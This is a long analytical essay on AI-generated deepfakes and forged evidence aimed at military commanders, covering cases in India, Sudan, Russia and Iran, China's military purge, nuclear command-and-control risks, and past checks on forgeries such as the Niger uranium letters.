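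The fakes continued in 2026. In July, during protests over a leaked university entrance exam, one had the chief of defence staff say that more than 30,000 soldiers had resigned, according to IANS's *Govt debunks Pak accounts spreading fake AI-generated video of CDS Gen Subramani* (2026). Others were much less threatening. An altered clip, debunked in Anika K's *Clip of COAS Dhiraj Seth Stating That Major Pratap Drank Urine* (2026), had the new army chief tell an absurd survival story. In November, a fake had a retired general warn that the border state of Arunachal Pradesh could be the next military flashpoint, according to Anika K's *No, Former Lt Gen Manoj Kumar Didn't Issue Warning About Arunachal Pradesh* (2026).

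There is no public sign that these clips led to any Indian officer losing their position or any unit disobeying orders. A serving general can deny a fake the same day, and the government has repeatedly backed its generals.

Videos of unnamed soldiers could be more dangerous. In July 2026 Indian agencies were investigating nearly 20 clips of apparent army personnel criticizing the government, according to Prokerala's *Intelligence agencies warn of deepfake campaign targeting Army amid CJP protests*. The uniforms had no name tags or insignia, so investigators struggled to identify anyone. Officials suspected that the videos were fabricated or misleading. Even if the soldiers don't exist, a determined search for them could still turn up real soldiers with similar opinions, much as the Vietnamese hunt for agent H122 produced hundreds of suspects.

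### Real and alleged fakes in Sudan

In Sudan's war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, people have believed fake recordings and rejected real ones. In March 2024, a fake recording portrayed the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and a senior officer discussing plans to attack civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examines 106 of the most-liked comments on a post that shared the recording. About 82 percent expressed distrust and 9 percent trust.

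Signs of AI made up only 10 percent of the reasons people gave for distrusting the recording, while suspicion of the person who posted it made up 37 percent. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended Burhan's supposed orders. The most-liked comments are not a fair sample of Sudanese opinion, but *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* makes a reasonable case that political loyalty protected people from this fake, though the same loyalty might make them believe a fake about somebody they disliked.

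A second recording came closer to forged evidence of a plot. In it, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, known as Hemedti, appeared to conspire with civilian politicians before the war. A member of the public had made it, either as satire or to warn people about AI. It had been declared AI-generated, but others later passed it off as authentic, and national television broadcast it. Hemedti was already at war with the army, so the army had nobody on his side left to purge, but the recording could have endangered the politicians.

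Army supporters also insisted early in the war that Hemedti was dead and that videos of him were AI fakes. In a survey by the fact-checking group Beam Reports, only 53 percent of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing of his death believed it was real. A commander whose own troops had such doubts would struggle to prove by video that he was still in charge.

Dismissing real recordings as fake did not always work. When the politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a genuine leaked recording in 2023, about 91 percent of 105 popular comments rejected his claim. Many people argued that AI could not yet produce inside jokes and overlapping voices. That argument was sensible at the time, but it is much weaker now that AI has improved.

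### Russian officers who deceive their own command

In 2023 Byman and colleagues imagined a fake video of enemy soldiers raising a flag in a city, which might persuade the defenders to flee. Russian units and pro-war bloggers began posting such videos at scale in June 2026, but some seem to be aimed at Russia's own generals. Analysts identified 35 suspected cases by the end of August, and detection software flagged at least 10 with high confidence, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026). The institute thinks most come from individual units and bloggers rather than a central programme, and that some units may be trying to show they have met the Kremlin's deadlines.

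One Russian pro-war channel said that a commander had hidden territorial losses by sending flag videos to his superiors, until they noticed a soldier whose legs did not touch the ground. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* quotes the post, which did not include the video. Sources told the Financial Times that exaggerated reports of captured towns pass from colonel to general and eventually to Putin, and that the army then bases new orders on positions it doesn't hold. One source said "Stalin shot people for doing this", according to NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026).

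On 30 July 2026 a Telegram source claimed that a senior general had dismissed the commanders of a regiment and one of its battalions over a video from the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz. Analysts had noticed a soldier in the video who was about three metres wide and suddenly vanished. This is the only known case in which officers may have lost their posts over an AI fake. It is also the best evidence so far that synthetic media can travel up a chain of command, although the video was forged evidence of success rather than disloyalty.

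The claim rests on one anonymous source, and it is unclear who made the video. The Institute for the Study of War says the unit published it, but it appeared on a blogger's channel, credited only to the blogger's "own sources". If the dismissals happened, the two officers may have been punished for their own fraud or for someone else's. A rival could exploit that uncertainty by making a clumsy flag video in another commander's name and waiting for an expert to expose it, which would incriminate the commander.

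### Treason rumours in Iran and elsewhere

The longest-running recent story of a traitor general seems to have spread without AI. Esmail Qaani commands the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that works with allied militias abroad. He disappeared from public view in late 2024 while Israel was killing his allies, and some outlets reported that Iran had interrogated him. In April 2025 a text-only post claimed that he was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. *No, Iranian General Didn't Flee To Israel* (Atienza, 2025) found this to be false. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, unverified claims spread that the Guards had detained or executed him (The National, *The commander who keeps surviving*, 2026). But in June Iranian state media were still quoting him as the force's commander (Press TV, *Quds commander*, 2026).

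In mid-2025 a Farsi-language account posted that "Qaani is not our spy", referring to the head of Iran's Quds Force. The Jerusalem Post called it the official account of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, while Ynet's *Account claiming Mossad links denies Iran's Quds Force chief is Israeli spy* treated the connection only as a claim. Whoever wrote the post, it probably did not help Qaani, since Mossad would also deny employing a real spy.

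Genuine material can also raise suspicions of disloyalty. On 13 June 2025, Mossad released real footage of its part in the attack on Iran's missiles and air defences. The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-Mossad chief* reports that it did so to confuse Tehran. The footage also gave Iranian investigators good reason to look for traitors.

In August 2026, an invented quotation circulated in which Ahmad Vahidi, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, admitted that Iran was developing nuclear weapons. It appeared first on a Hindu nationalist account in India and then on the English-language account of an Israeli television channel. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu then repeated it in a speech as something "we heard today", according to Ynet's *How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu* (2026). Ynet searched extensively and found no Iranian source for it. Nobody has shown that AI was involved,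 but one made-up statement was enough to misrepresent Iran's nuclear plans to the Israeli government, which had recently been at war with Iran.

Fair Observer's *Xi Jinping's China* (2026) describes how AI-doctored videos fed rumours of a coup in China after General Zhang Youxia was arrested in January 2026. Because the videos followed the arrest, they can't have caused it. In West Africa, the best-known fakes promote a military ruler, Burkina Faso's Captain Ibrahim Traoré. Hundreds of clips show invented crowds and celebrity endorsements for him, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*.

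### Why many makers do not try to deceive

Many people who make political fakes don't need anyone to think the fakes are real. *Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. It found few deceptive attacks on candidates. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious. One consultant made a candidate's picture cartoonish because the audience would take in the message whether or not the image looked real.

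Creators also feared prosecution and the loss of future work. One founder of an AI company stopped making deepfakes after a scandal over a fake of an actress, and later added a visible watermark to his work. The researchers point out that these pressures don't affect anonymous accounts or foreign governments.

The findings help explain why so many public fakes are crude, but they give little reason to worry less about forged evidence of disloyalty. An obviously fake video can still mock a general, but anyone using a forgery to have him purged for plotting needs it to pass as real. A rival inside the regime might fear discovery far more than an influencer does, but would also have much more to gain.

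The best defence in Taiwan also depended on publicity. The head of a fact-checking centre recognized a fake of an American politician because a real statement of that kind would have caused an international outcry, and there had been none. The same test would not expose forged evidence of a secret plot, because an investigator would not expect a real plot to have caused a public reaction.

AI may be more useful for producing many messages than for making realistic fakes. Indian operators used it to vary the wording of mass posts so that the posts seemed to come from many different people. The same technique could make one accusation against an officer look like a dozen independent reports.

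### The cases nobody would hear about

The public record is good evidence about only some effects. If a brigade had left its trenches or marched on Kyiv because of a video, the enemy, journalists and the rest of the army would have noticed. Russia's supporters have tried to provoke such acts since 2022, in a war that thousands of people follow closely, without any confirmed success. So it is fairly safe to conclude that public fakes rarely provoke troops to act this way, at least when leaders they trust can respond quickly.

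A forged file handed to a security service might leave no public trace. If the service believed the file, it would treat it as genuine intelligence and keep it secret. If it recognized the forgery, it might still say nothing, to avoid embarrassment or to mislead the forger. The two known cases that involved private channels became public only because the former Legion members went to reporters in one and a pro-war blogger mocked a Russian commander in the other.

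The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that none have occurred if such cases are rarely discovered. Suppose AI forgeries had caused *n* purges, each with an independent chance *d* of becoming known by now. The chance of hearing about none of them would be (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* were 50 percent, ten purges would almost certainly have produced at least one public case. If *d* were 5 percent, there would be a 60 percent chance of hearing about none of the ten, and it would take 59 purges to bring that chance below 5 percent. Nobody knows the true value of *d*, but it is probably low in closed autocracies.

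The number of known cases may rise with time. Turkish courts took about five years to accept that the Sledgehammer files were false, even though experts for the defendants could examine them, and really convincing AI fakes have existed for less time than that. The known cases are also a biased sample, because fact-checkers most easily catch fakes with obvious faults, and a fake that fooled everyone would still be counted as genuine.

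Governments have reasons to attempt secret forgeries. Byman and colleagues expected governments to use deepfakes for targeted military and intelligence purposes as well as propaganda, and thought that even some democracies would be tempted. They proposed that American agencies weigh the risks before each use, through a "Deepfakes Equities Process" modelled on the one for deciding whether to exploit or disclose software flaws.

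None of this is evidence that such purges have happened. Outsiders can't tell a perfectly hidden forgery from no forgery, so secrecy isn't evidence for them either. Better evidence would be a defector's account, a leaked case file whose recordings later proved false, or a forger boasting about the operation, as Captain Léger did after the purge in Algeria.

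## Purges and suspicion in nuclear-armed states

A purge removes some of an army's commanders. In a nuclear-armed state, it can also remove people who guard the warheads, pass on launch orders or judge whether a warning of attack is real. A leader who distrusts those people has to decide how much control over the weapons to leave them.

### Always and never

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment that allow authorized nuclear use and prevent unauthorized use. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these two aims the always/never problem, because states need their nuclear weapons always to be usable when they want them and never to be used otherwise (Narang 2020). Positive control keeps the weapons usable through measures such as spare communication lines and crews on constant duty. Negative control prevents unauthorized use through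 measures such as coded locks, warheads stored away from their missiles, and rules that two people must act together.

The aims conflict because most negative controls add a step that can fail. In a hypothetical example, each officer has a 5 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to carry out a valid order and a 1 percent chance of being willing to fire without one.

| Who can fire | Chance that a valid order fails | Chance of an unauthorized launch |
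|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| Three officers, who must all agree | 14 percent | 1 in a million |
| Any one of three officers | 1 in 8,000 | 3 percent |

A forged accusation would change the leader's estimate of the second risk. If it persuades him that an officer's 1 percent is really 20, he may require more people to agree or take the codes away from the officer altogether. If a purge then leaves posts empty and the remaining officers frightened, the 5 percent might rise too. At 20 percent, a valid order that needed three officers would fail about half the time. (Real officers do not act independently. Three friends from the same academy may all obey or all refuse.)

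In a 1992 article on new nuclear powers, Feaver distinguished assertive control, in which only political leaders have the ability to use the weapons, from delegative control, in which field commanders have it. He expected leaders who distrusted their officers to choose assertive control, and leaders who feared losing the weapons in a surprise attack to delegate. Western analysts have cited the early Soviet arsenal as an example of distrust, because KGB troops rather than the army guarded many of the warheads. The United States delegated some control. A chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* discusses a memorandum from President Eisenhower that authorized military action in advance, without specifying exactly when or how commanders would take it.

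Narang argued in *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2019) that this division is too rigid. Every state gives up the ability to use the weapons at some point, whether or not it also gives up the authority, but states differ in when they do so. According to Arceneaux's *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023), states that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis run a higher risk of unintended escalation.

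A leader who distrusts his officers will tend to delegate late, which by Arceneaux's argument is the safer choice. But late delegation has its own dangers. An enemy who knows that only the leader can order a launch has more reason to strike him first, and the leader knows this. If he does finally hand over control, he does so in a hurry, perhaps to officers he recently promoted to replace those he had arrested.

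There is little evidence on this. Narang acknowledges that outsiders mostly infer a state's command-and-control arrangements from its broader nuclear strategy. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, found that scholars had paid little attention to the subject since the 1990s.

### China's purge since 2022

The largest purge now under way in a nuclear-armed state began in China's Rocket Force, which controls the country's land-based nuclear missiles. In July 2023 Xi Jinping replaced the force's commander and political commissar with officers from the navy and the air force. In October 2025 the party expelled the new commander, Wang Houbin, along with He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and Miao Hua, who had run the commission's political department. In May 2026 a court gave suspended death sentences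 to two former defence ministers, one of whom, Wei Fenghe, had been the Rocket Force's first commander.

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia, Xi's deputy on the commission, and General Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Zhang's father had been a close friend of Xi's father, and diplomats had long regarded Zhang as Xi's closest military ally. The legislature removed both generals from the state version of the commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). They kept their seats on the more powerful party version for the time being. On 21 September the Politburo expelled them from the party and announced that military prosecutors would take over their cases. The Central Committee confirmed their expulsions on 29 October, along with 31 others.

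That left only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin on the seven-member commission, and the other five seats were still empty on 4 November (Mann, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, 2026). James Char, a scholar in Singapore, told The Straits Times that he did not expect Xi to fill them before the party congress in late 2027 (*China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026).

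The gaps extend well below the commission. Nye and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Stability and the Rebuilding of Xi's Military*, counted 27 posts that a full general or admiral should hold and could confirm an occupant for only six. Lieutenant generals held about 20 of the posts in an acting capacity. Li (2026), in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, cites a February estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the purge had probably removed more than 100 senior commanders since 2022. That estimate includes officers who had merely disappeared from public view, some of whom may be ill or retired.

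Xi has begun to promote replacements. In July he made two officers full generals, according to the Associated Press' *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026). One was the commander of the air force, and the other, Zhang Shuguang, also became head of the commission's anti-corruption investigators.

### Official reasons and other explanations

Investigators found that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taken huge bribes for promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The state news agency gave no dates, sums or names of those who paid. The official army newspaper added that the two had undermined the party's absolute leadership over the military.

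Some of the corruption is probably real. Officers in China's military have bought promotions for decades, and the Rocket Force had spent heavily on new missiles and silos. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had linked the Rocket Force purge to missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that did not open properly. The report relied on unnamed officials, and specialists disagreed about whether to take the claim about water literally. In *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026), Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore said the people expelled had risen during ten years of Xi's own anti-corruption campaign, which he took as a sign of how serious the problem remains.

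But if corruption was widespread, it does not explain the choice of targets very well, because Xi could have found grounds to purge almost any general. Other analysts, cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026), think he was removing obstacles to extending his rule at the 2027 congress. Char points out that the purge removed Zhang Youxia, Miao Hua and their protégés, which strengthened Xi's position. These explanations are compatible, because a general who commits a crime by selling promotions also gains a following, which can make him a political threat.

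Nye and Sun attribute the timing to a truce with the United States, which they argue eased the pressure from abroad and gave Xi the quiet he needed to dismantle and rebuild his high command. This resembles Sudduth's finding that rulers purge when it is safe, but Sudduth was writing about the danger from officers rather than from other countries.

Nothing public suggests that anyone forged evidence against these generals, with or without AI. Soon after the investigation began, the Wall Street Journal reported that Zhang Youxia was accused of passing nuclear secrets to the United States. The statement announcing his expulsion contains no such charge, and nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the charge was false, too sensitive to publish or never part of the case.

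If there were forged evidence in the files, it would be hard to expose. The Central Military Commission's own disciplinary body investigated the two generals. At the October meeting, the Central Committee adopted reports on the offenders from the party's discipline commission and the Central Military Commission, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). By then the military commission consisted of Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who oversees military discipline, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). So Xi was the only commission member who could question the investigators' evidence from outside the disciplinary body. In Vietnam, Tran Dang Ninh could reopen the H122 case partly because he had not ordered the arrests.

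The purge has also made new accusations easier to believe. Nye and Sun say that promotion to full general depends on patronage, so when a patron falls, everyone he promoted comes under suspicion. Those officers' service records already connect them to a traitor, so a forger who wanted to ruin one of them would not have to invent a connection.

### Has the purge weakened China's forces?

China's government maintains that the purge has made its army stronger. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), issued for the October meeting, says the party has removed serious dangers hidden within the military. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers improves cohesion and combat effectiveness. The argument has some merit for the Rocket Force, because if its officers were accepting faulty missiles,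 removing them may eventually make the arsenal more reliable.

Most foreign analysts expect at least temporary damage. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study based partly on interviews with foreign personnel who have dealt directly with Chinese forces, concludes that the loss of so many operational commanders would probably reduce combat effectiveness. It also questions whether the replacements are good at fighting or merely loyal. Zhang Youxia, who fought in China's 1979 war with Vietnam, was the most senior officer with combat experience. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the army has protected its routine operations from the turmoil but would probably have trouble with something as complicated as an invasion of Taiwan.

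Nye and Sun compare Xi's purge with Stalin's, in which the Soviet state arrested or otherwise punished more than half of 1,844 officers of general rank and executed at least 780. The Red Army then suffered enormous losses against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. The comparison is useful but one-sided. In August 1939, just after the purge ended, the same army destroyed a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol in Mongolia. Terrain, cold and a foolish plan also contributed heavily to its later failures in Finland. Xi, moreover, has imprisoned or retired most of his victims rather than having them shot.

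China's equipment, meanwhile, keeps improving. In December 2025 the Pentagon called its military build-up "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). China has continued to test weapons and hold increasingly complex exercises.

This debate is mostly about Taiwan and reveals little about nuclear control, which requires far fewer people. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so a leader could distrust missile officers without much risk. It has since built hundreds of silos and practised launching before incoming missiles land. Faster launches depend more on officers' judgement and on honest reports from below, and China has replaced the command of its missile force twice during this shift.

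### Nuclear control during past upheavals

On the night of 21 April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. France had a nuclear device awaiting a test at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, and the government could not be sure which side the officers near it would take. By one account, General Maurice Challe, a leader of the revolt, asked the commander of the test site not to set the device off. De Gaulle ordered the test to go ahead, and it took place on 25 April as the revolt was collapsing. The yield was less than a kiloton, far below what the designers had planned.

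The test was already in preparation, and historians still disagree about how far the revolt changed the schedule, so the popular claim that Paris exploded the bomb to keep it from the rebels is uncertain. The bomb was also a single experimental device, not a weapon in service. Still, the episode shows that a government which distrusted the custodians of its only available bomb had few good options. It could leave the device where it was, try to move it through disputed territory, or detonate it.

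**China, 1966–71.** Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a mass campaign against supposed enemies in the party and state, less than two years after China's first nuclear test. Premier Zhou Enlai tried to keep the campaign out of the nuclear programme and partly succeeded, since China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, but factional struggles still reached the laboratories. In late 1969, after a fatal explosion and other mishaps at the Qinghai plant where China had built its first bombs, investigators arrived and treated the accidents as sabotage. By Chinese accounts, they accused large numbers of the staff of being spies or counter-revolutionaries, and some of the accused were shot or died under persecution. The investigators needed no forged evidence to blame real accidents on imagined enemy agents.

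In October 1969, Mao's deputy Lin Biao, who feared a surprise Soviet attack, put the armed forces on high alert, including the small nuclear missile force. He seems to have done so before Mao approved the order. Mao was reportedly furious, and after Lin died in 1971 while fleeing after an alleged failed plot, the party described the alert as a rehearsal for seizing power. Some historians think Lin was only carrying out Mao's general wishes too eagerly. Either way, Mao and Lin apparently disagreed about who could raise the alert level of a nuclear-armed state, at a time when Soviet forces were watching for signs of attack.

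On 18 August 1991, coup plotters led by the head of the KGB cut the telephone lines to Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday villa in Crimea. The officers who carried his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorizing a launch, also lost contact with Moscow. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister and one of the plotters, had his own briefcase, as did the chief of the general staff. Accounts differ on whether the two men could have ordered a launch without the president. The American analyst Bruce Blair later reported that the commanders of the air force, the navy and the missile force had privately agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters. The coup collapsed within three days.

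If Blair was right, the arsenal was safest with officers prepared to disobey their own minister. A leader who removed all such officers would lose a safeguard against a coup of this kind. Gorbachev's choice of minister also shows how badly a leader can misjudge loyalty in a purge. In 1987, after a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, Gorbachev dismissed the defence minister and other senior officers, and promoted Yazov over more senior generals.

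Nobody used a nuclear weapon without authority in any of the three crises, which is reassuring but not very strong evidence. Even if each crisis had a 63 percent chance of disaster, there would be a 5 percent chance that all three would pass without one (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The true risk was surely much lower, but three cases cannot establish that. Algiers and Moscow also differ from a case of forged evidence because the disloyalty there was real, so suspicion of officers was sensible. Only the investigation in Qinghai resembles what a forger would want to cause, and it harmed the people who built the weapons rather than control over their use.

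### An accusation of disloyalty in Washington

Accusations from outside official channels can also reach the leader of a nuclear-armed democracy. On 2 April 2025 Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist with no government post, met President Donald Trump in the Oval Office and, according to several news organizations, urged him to dismiss officials she considered disloyal. The next day the administration removed General Timothy Haugh, who led the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, and Wendy Noble, his civilian deputy at the NSA, from their posts. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and produces the codes that authenticate American nuclear orders.

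Loomer wrote afterwards that Haugh and Noble had been disloyal to the president. Her stated reasons were mainly about association. She claimed that General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whom Trump regards as an enemy, had picked Haugh for the job.

The administration published no detailed reason. The Pentagon thanked Haugh for his service. Trump told reporters that he would always let go of people he did not like, people who could not do the job and people who might have loyalties to someone else. He acknowledged that he sometimes listened to Loomer's recommendations, but denied that she was behind the dismissals of several National Security Council staff that week. His supporters say a president is entitled to senior officers he trusts, and the law gives him wide power to choose them.

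Members of both parties objected. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, asked how removing an experienced general during major Chinese cyberattacks made Americans safer. Senator Mitch McConnell, a Republican, asked what standard the administration was applying if decades of military experience were not enough.

No one has suggested that Loomer showed the president anything forged, and the evidence for her part in the decision comes from her own account and from unnamed officials. But a private person was able to bring an accusation of disloyalty straight to the president, and Haugh, the general she accused, was dismissed within about a day of the meeting. A convincing forged recording could reach the president the same way, without an analyst checking it first. The consequences of Haugh's dismissal were much milder than in an autocracy, though. He was not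 arrested, his deputy at Cyber Command took over, and members of Congress could publicly demand an explanation without fearing for their safety.

### Inexperienced commanders

There is good evidence from conventional armies that a purge leaves inexperienced people in charge at a dangerous moment. In 1937, for example, a Soviet captain had to lead a division. Statistical work on coup-proofing and battlefield performance also supports this idea.

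The best evidence for nuclear forces is a case in which an officer's experience helped. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he knew the new system well enough to distrust it. He later said that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. A purge could replace someone like Petrov with a newcomer who trusts the computer or fears that hesitating will look like treason. No known nuclear false alarm has happened this way, so a purge leading to a mistaken launch remains hypothetical, although purges and false alarms have occurred separately.

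### Advisers afraid to report bad news

Frightened subordinates have misinformed other leaders too, including leaders with nuclear weapons. In March 2022 American and British officials said that Vladimir Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the invasion of Ukraine was going. Both governments were arming Ukraine and had reason to embarrass him, but their claim is easier to believe because Russian officers later faked flag-raising videos for their superiors.

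Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and false evaluations among the ways corruption could weaken China's forces in a war. If the Bloomberg report about missiles was accurate, somebody had certified that they worked. A purge punishes such lying but can also encourage it. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that Chinese officials now face punishment for both mistakes and inaction, so they focus on visible activity and on reporting the numbers their superiors want. He was describing civilians, and military officers may behave differently, although their investigators have at least as much power.

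A leader misinformed in this way might start a war because he overestimates his forces. This has precedents, since Putin apparently expected a quick victory in 2022. A leader might also learn during a war that his forces are worse than he thought, and fear for his nuclear weapons, though this danger is so far hypothetical.

### Rivals who misread a purge

Foreign governments can see that generals have disappeared but usually not why, and they may conclude that the army is too weak to fight. German leaders drew that conclusion about the Red Army after Stalin's purge and the army's poor showing in Finland, and it made them more confident when they invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Nye and Sun draw a similar but milder conclusion about China. They argue that Washington should use the years China's military spends rebuilding to extract concessions that Beijing would otherwise refuse. They may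 be right about China's weakness, but a leader who believes rivals are exploiting his purge has a reason to demonstrate strength.

A rival could also make the opposite mistake and read a purge as preparation for war, assuming that the leader is removing officers who would object. In 1969, with China's army and government in turmoil, Soviet officials sounded out foreign contacts about how their governments would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Border fighting that March was the main cause, but the Cultural Revolution had helped persuade Soviet leaders that Mao was unpredictable. The Soviet Union never carried out the strike. Both kinds of misreading have occurred, but there are no cases in which a purge was the main cause of a nuclear crisis.

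By contrast, the United States did not put its nuclear forces on higher alert during the coup of August 1991, when the Soviet president was out of power for three days. Relations between the two countries were unusually good, and American officials had many contacts in Moscow whom they could ask, far more than they have in Beijing today.

### A forgery taken for an attack on the command

Suppose a nuclear-armed state discovers that evidence against its missile commander is forged. Its leaders would clear him, but they would want to know who had tried to remove him, and why now. If they discovered the forgery during a crisis, they might conclude that an enemy was trying to cripple their nuclear command before striking.

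The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and control, even non-nuclear ones, among the extreme circumstances in which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine contains a similar condition about attacks on critical sites that would undermine its nuclear response. A forged letter would not meet either description. But a forger has to break into a military network to plant a file there, and the victim may not be able to tell whether the intruder did anything besides plant the file.

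Foreign analysts have given China specific grounds for suspicion. Jones and colleagues recommend that in wartime the United States aggressively attack Chinese military networks to "sow discord, create command uncertainty" and worsen tensions between commanders and political commissars. This advice has a sound military reason, since an army whose officers distrust one another fights badly. But a single commission oversees China's conventional and nuclear forces, and the Rocket Force operates both kinds of missile. Beijing might not be able to tell an attack meant to confuse an invasion fleet from one meant to disable its nuclear deterrent.

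The political scientist James Johnson describes a related danger in his work on catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two others into fighting. In one of his scenarios, a state uses hackers to produce a deepfake of another country's senior commanders planning a surprise attack, and leaks it into the intelligence systems of the supposed target, which overreacts. The target might prepare to strike first, while the commanders' own leader might wonder whether they were planning an attack without permission.

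Johnson's scenarios are thought experiments, and no known crisis has unfolded like one. They usually require the forgery to arrive at exactly the right time, the victim to trust it, and nobody to ask for confirmation. Fakes of Indian commanders circulated after the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, which are nuclear-armed rivals, but there is no public sign that either country changed its nuclear posture because of them. A government could use a hotline to deny responsibility for a forgery, but a guilty government would also deny it.

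The time available to judge evidence also matters. The case against Zhang Youxia took eight months from the announcement of an investigation to his expulsion, whereas Petrov had minutes. Officials who discover a forgery in peacetime have weeks to trace its source and to consider domestic rivals and criminals as well as foreign states. They would have very little time if they discovered it during a naval blockade, with the missile commander already under arrest and his replacement three days into the job.

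## Safeguards and their record

A leader who hears a recording of a general plotting needs someone who can check whether it is real, and must be willing to wait for the answer. Governments have several safeguards against false evidence, though they designed most of them for other purposes. An autocrat who fears a coup may reject the most useful safeguards, because anyone with enough standing to clear an accused general may also have enough to challenge the ruler.

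### The Niger uranium letters

The best-documented check on forged papers involved weapons, not disloyalty. In late 2001 and early 2002, an allied intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about an alleged deal between Iraq and Niger. One described the sale of 500 tons of uranium and gave what it called the "verbatim text" of the agreement, according to the WMD Commission, which reviewed American intelligence on Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Analysts in Washington therefore read the forger's words without seeing the letterhead, stamps or signatures.

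In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about the deal. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but recalled a 1999 meeting with Iraqis who he thought had wanted to discuss uranium. *Niger Conclusions*, part of a 2004 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee, found that Wilson's trip changed no analyst's mind. Most analysts thought it made the deal more believable. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) thought it supported its own view that Niger was unlikely to be willing or able to sell.

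The papers themselves reached the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, from an Italian journalist. INR warned other agencies that month that they might be fake. But the CIA officers who first received them kept no copies, and the CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for any until months later. A CIA officer discovered that the agency had no copy only after INR sent it two more warnings in January 2003, according to a declassified document released by the Department of Justice. On 28 January, President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa, citing British intelligence.

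A week later the United States passed the papers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that was inspecting Iraq's nuclear sites. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* describes how staff compared the papers' form, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. On 7 March the agency announced that the papers were not authentic. They contained misspellings and the wrong titles for officials, cited an out-of-date law, and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days later, did not dispute the finding.

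As with the Sledgehammer files, a forger using AI could have avoided most of these slips. INR doubted that Niger could or would make such a sale, and that objection would have been harder to overcome because it did not depend on the paperwork. An investigator with a flawless recording of a plotters' meeting can likewise ask whether the meeting could have happened.

The checks were easy, but five months passed before anyone with authority made them properly. The Senate committee concluded that even after CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts had the papers and INR's warning, they did not read them closely enough to see the obvious faults. INR's dissent appeared in the main intelligence estimate of October 2002, but in the rush to finish, it ended up by accident in a section about aluminium tubes. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked in January why analysts thought Iraq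 was reviving its nuclear programme, the CIA cited the uranium reports and left out the doubts about them.

A correction can also fail to reach people who rely on the original claim. In May 2002 the Defense Department's human intelligence service warned that an Iraqi source had invented a story about mobile weapons laboratories, but it never recalled his report. By July, the WMD Commission found, analysts were using the report again. An officer who has been cleared faces a similar risk if the accusation stays in his file and the correction goes somewhere else.

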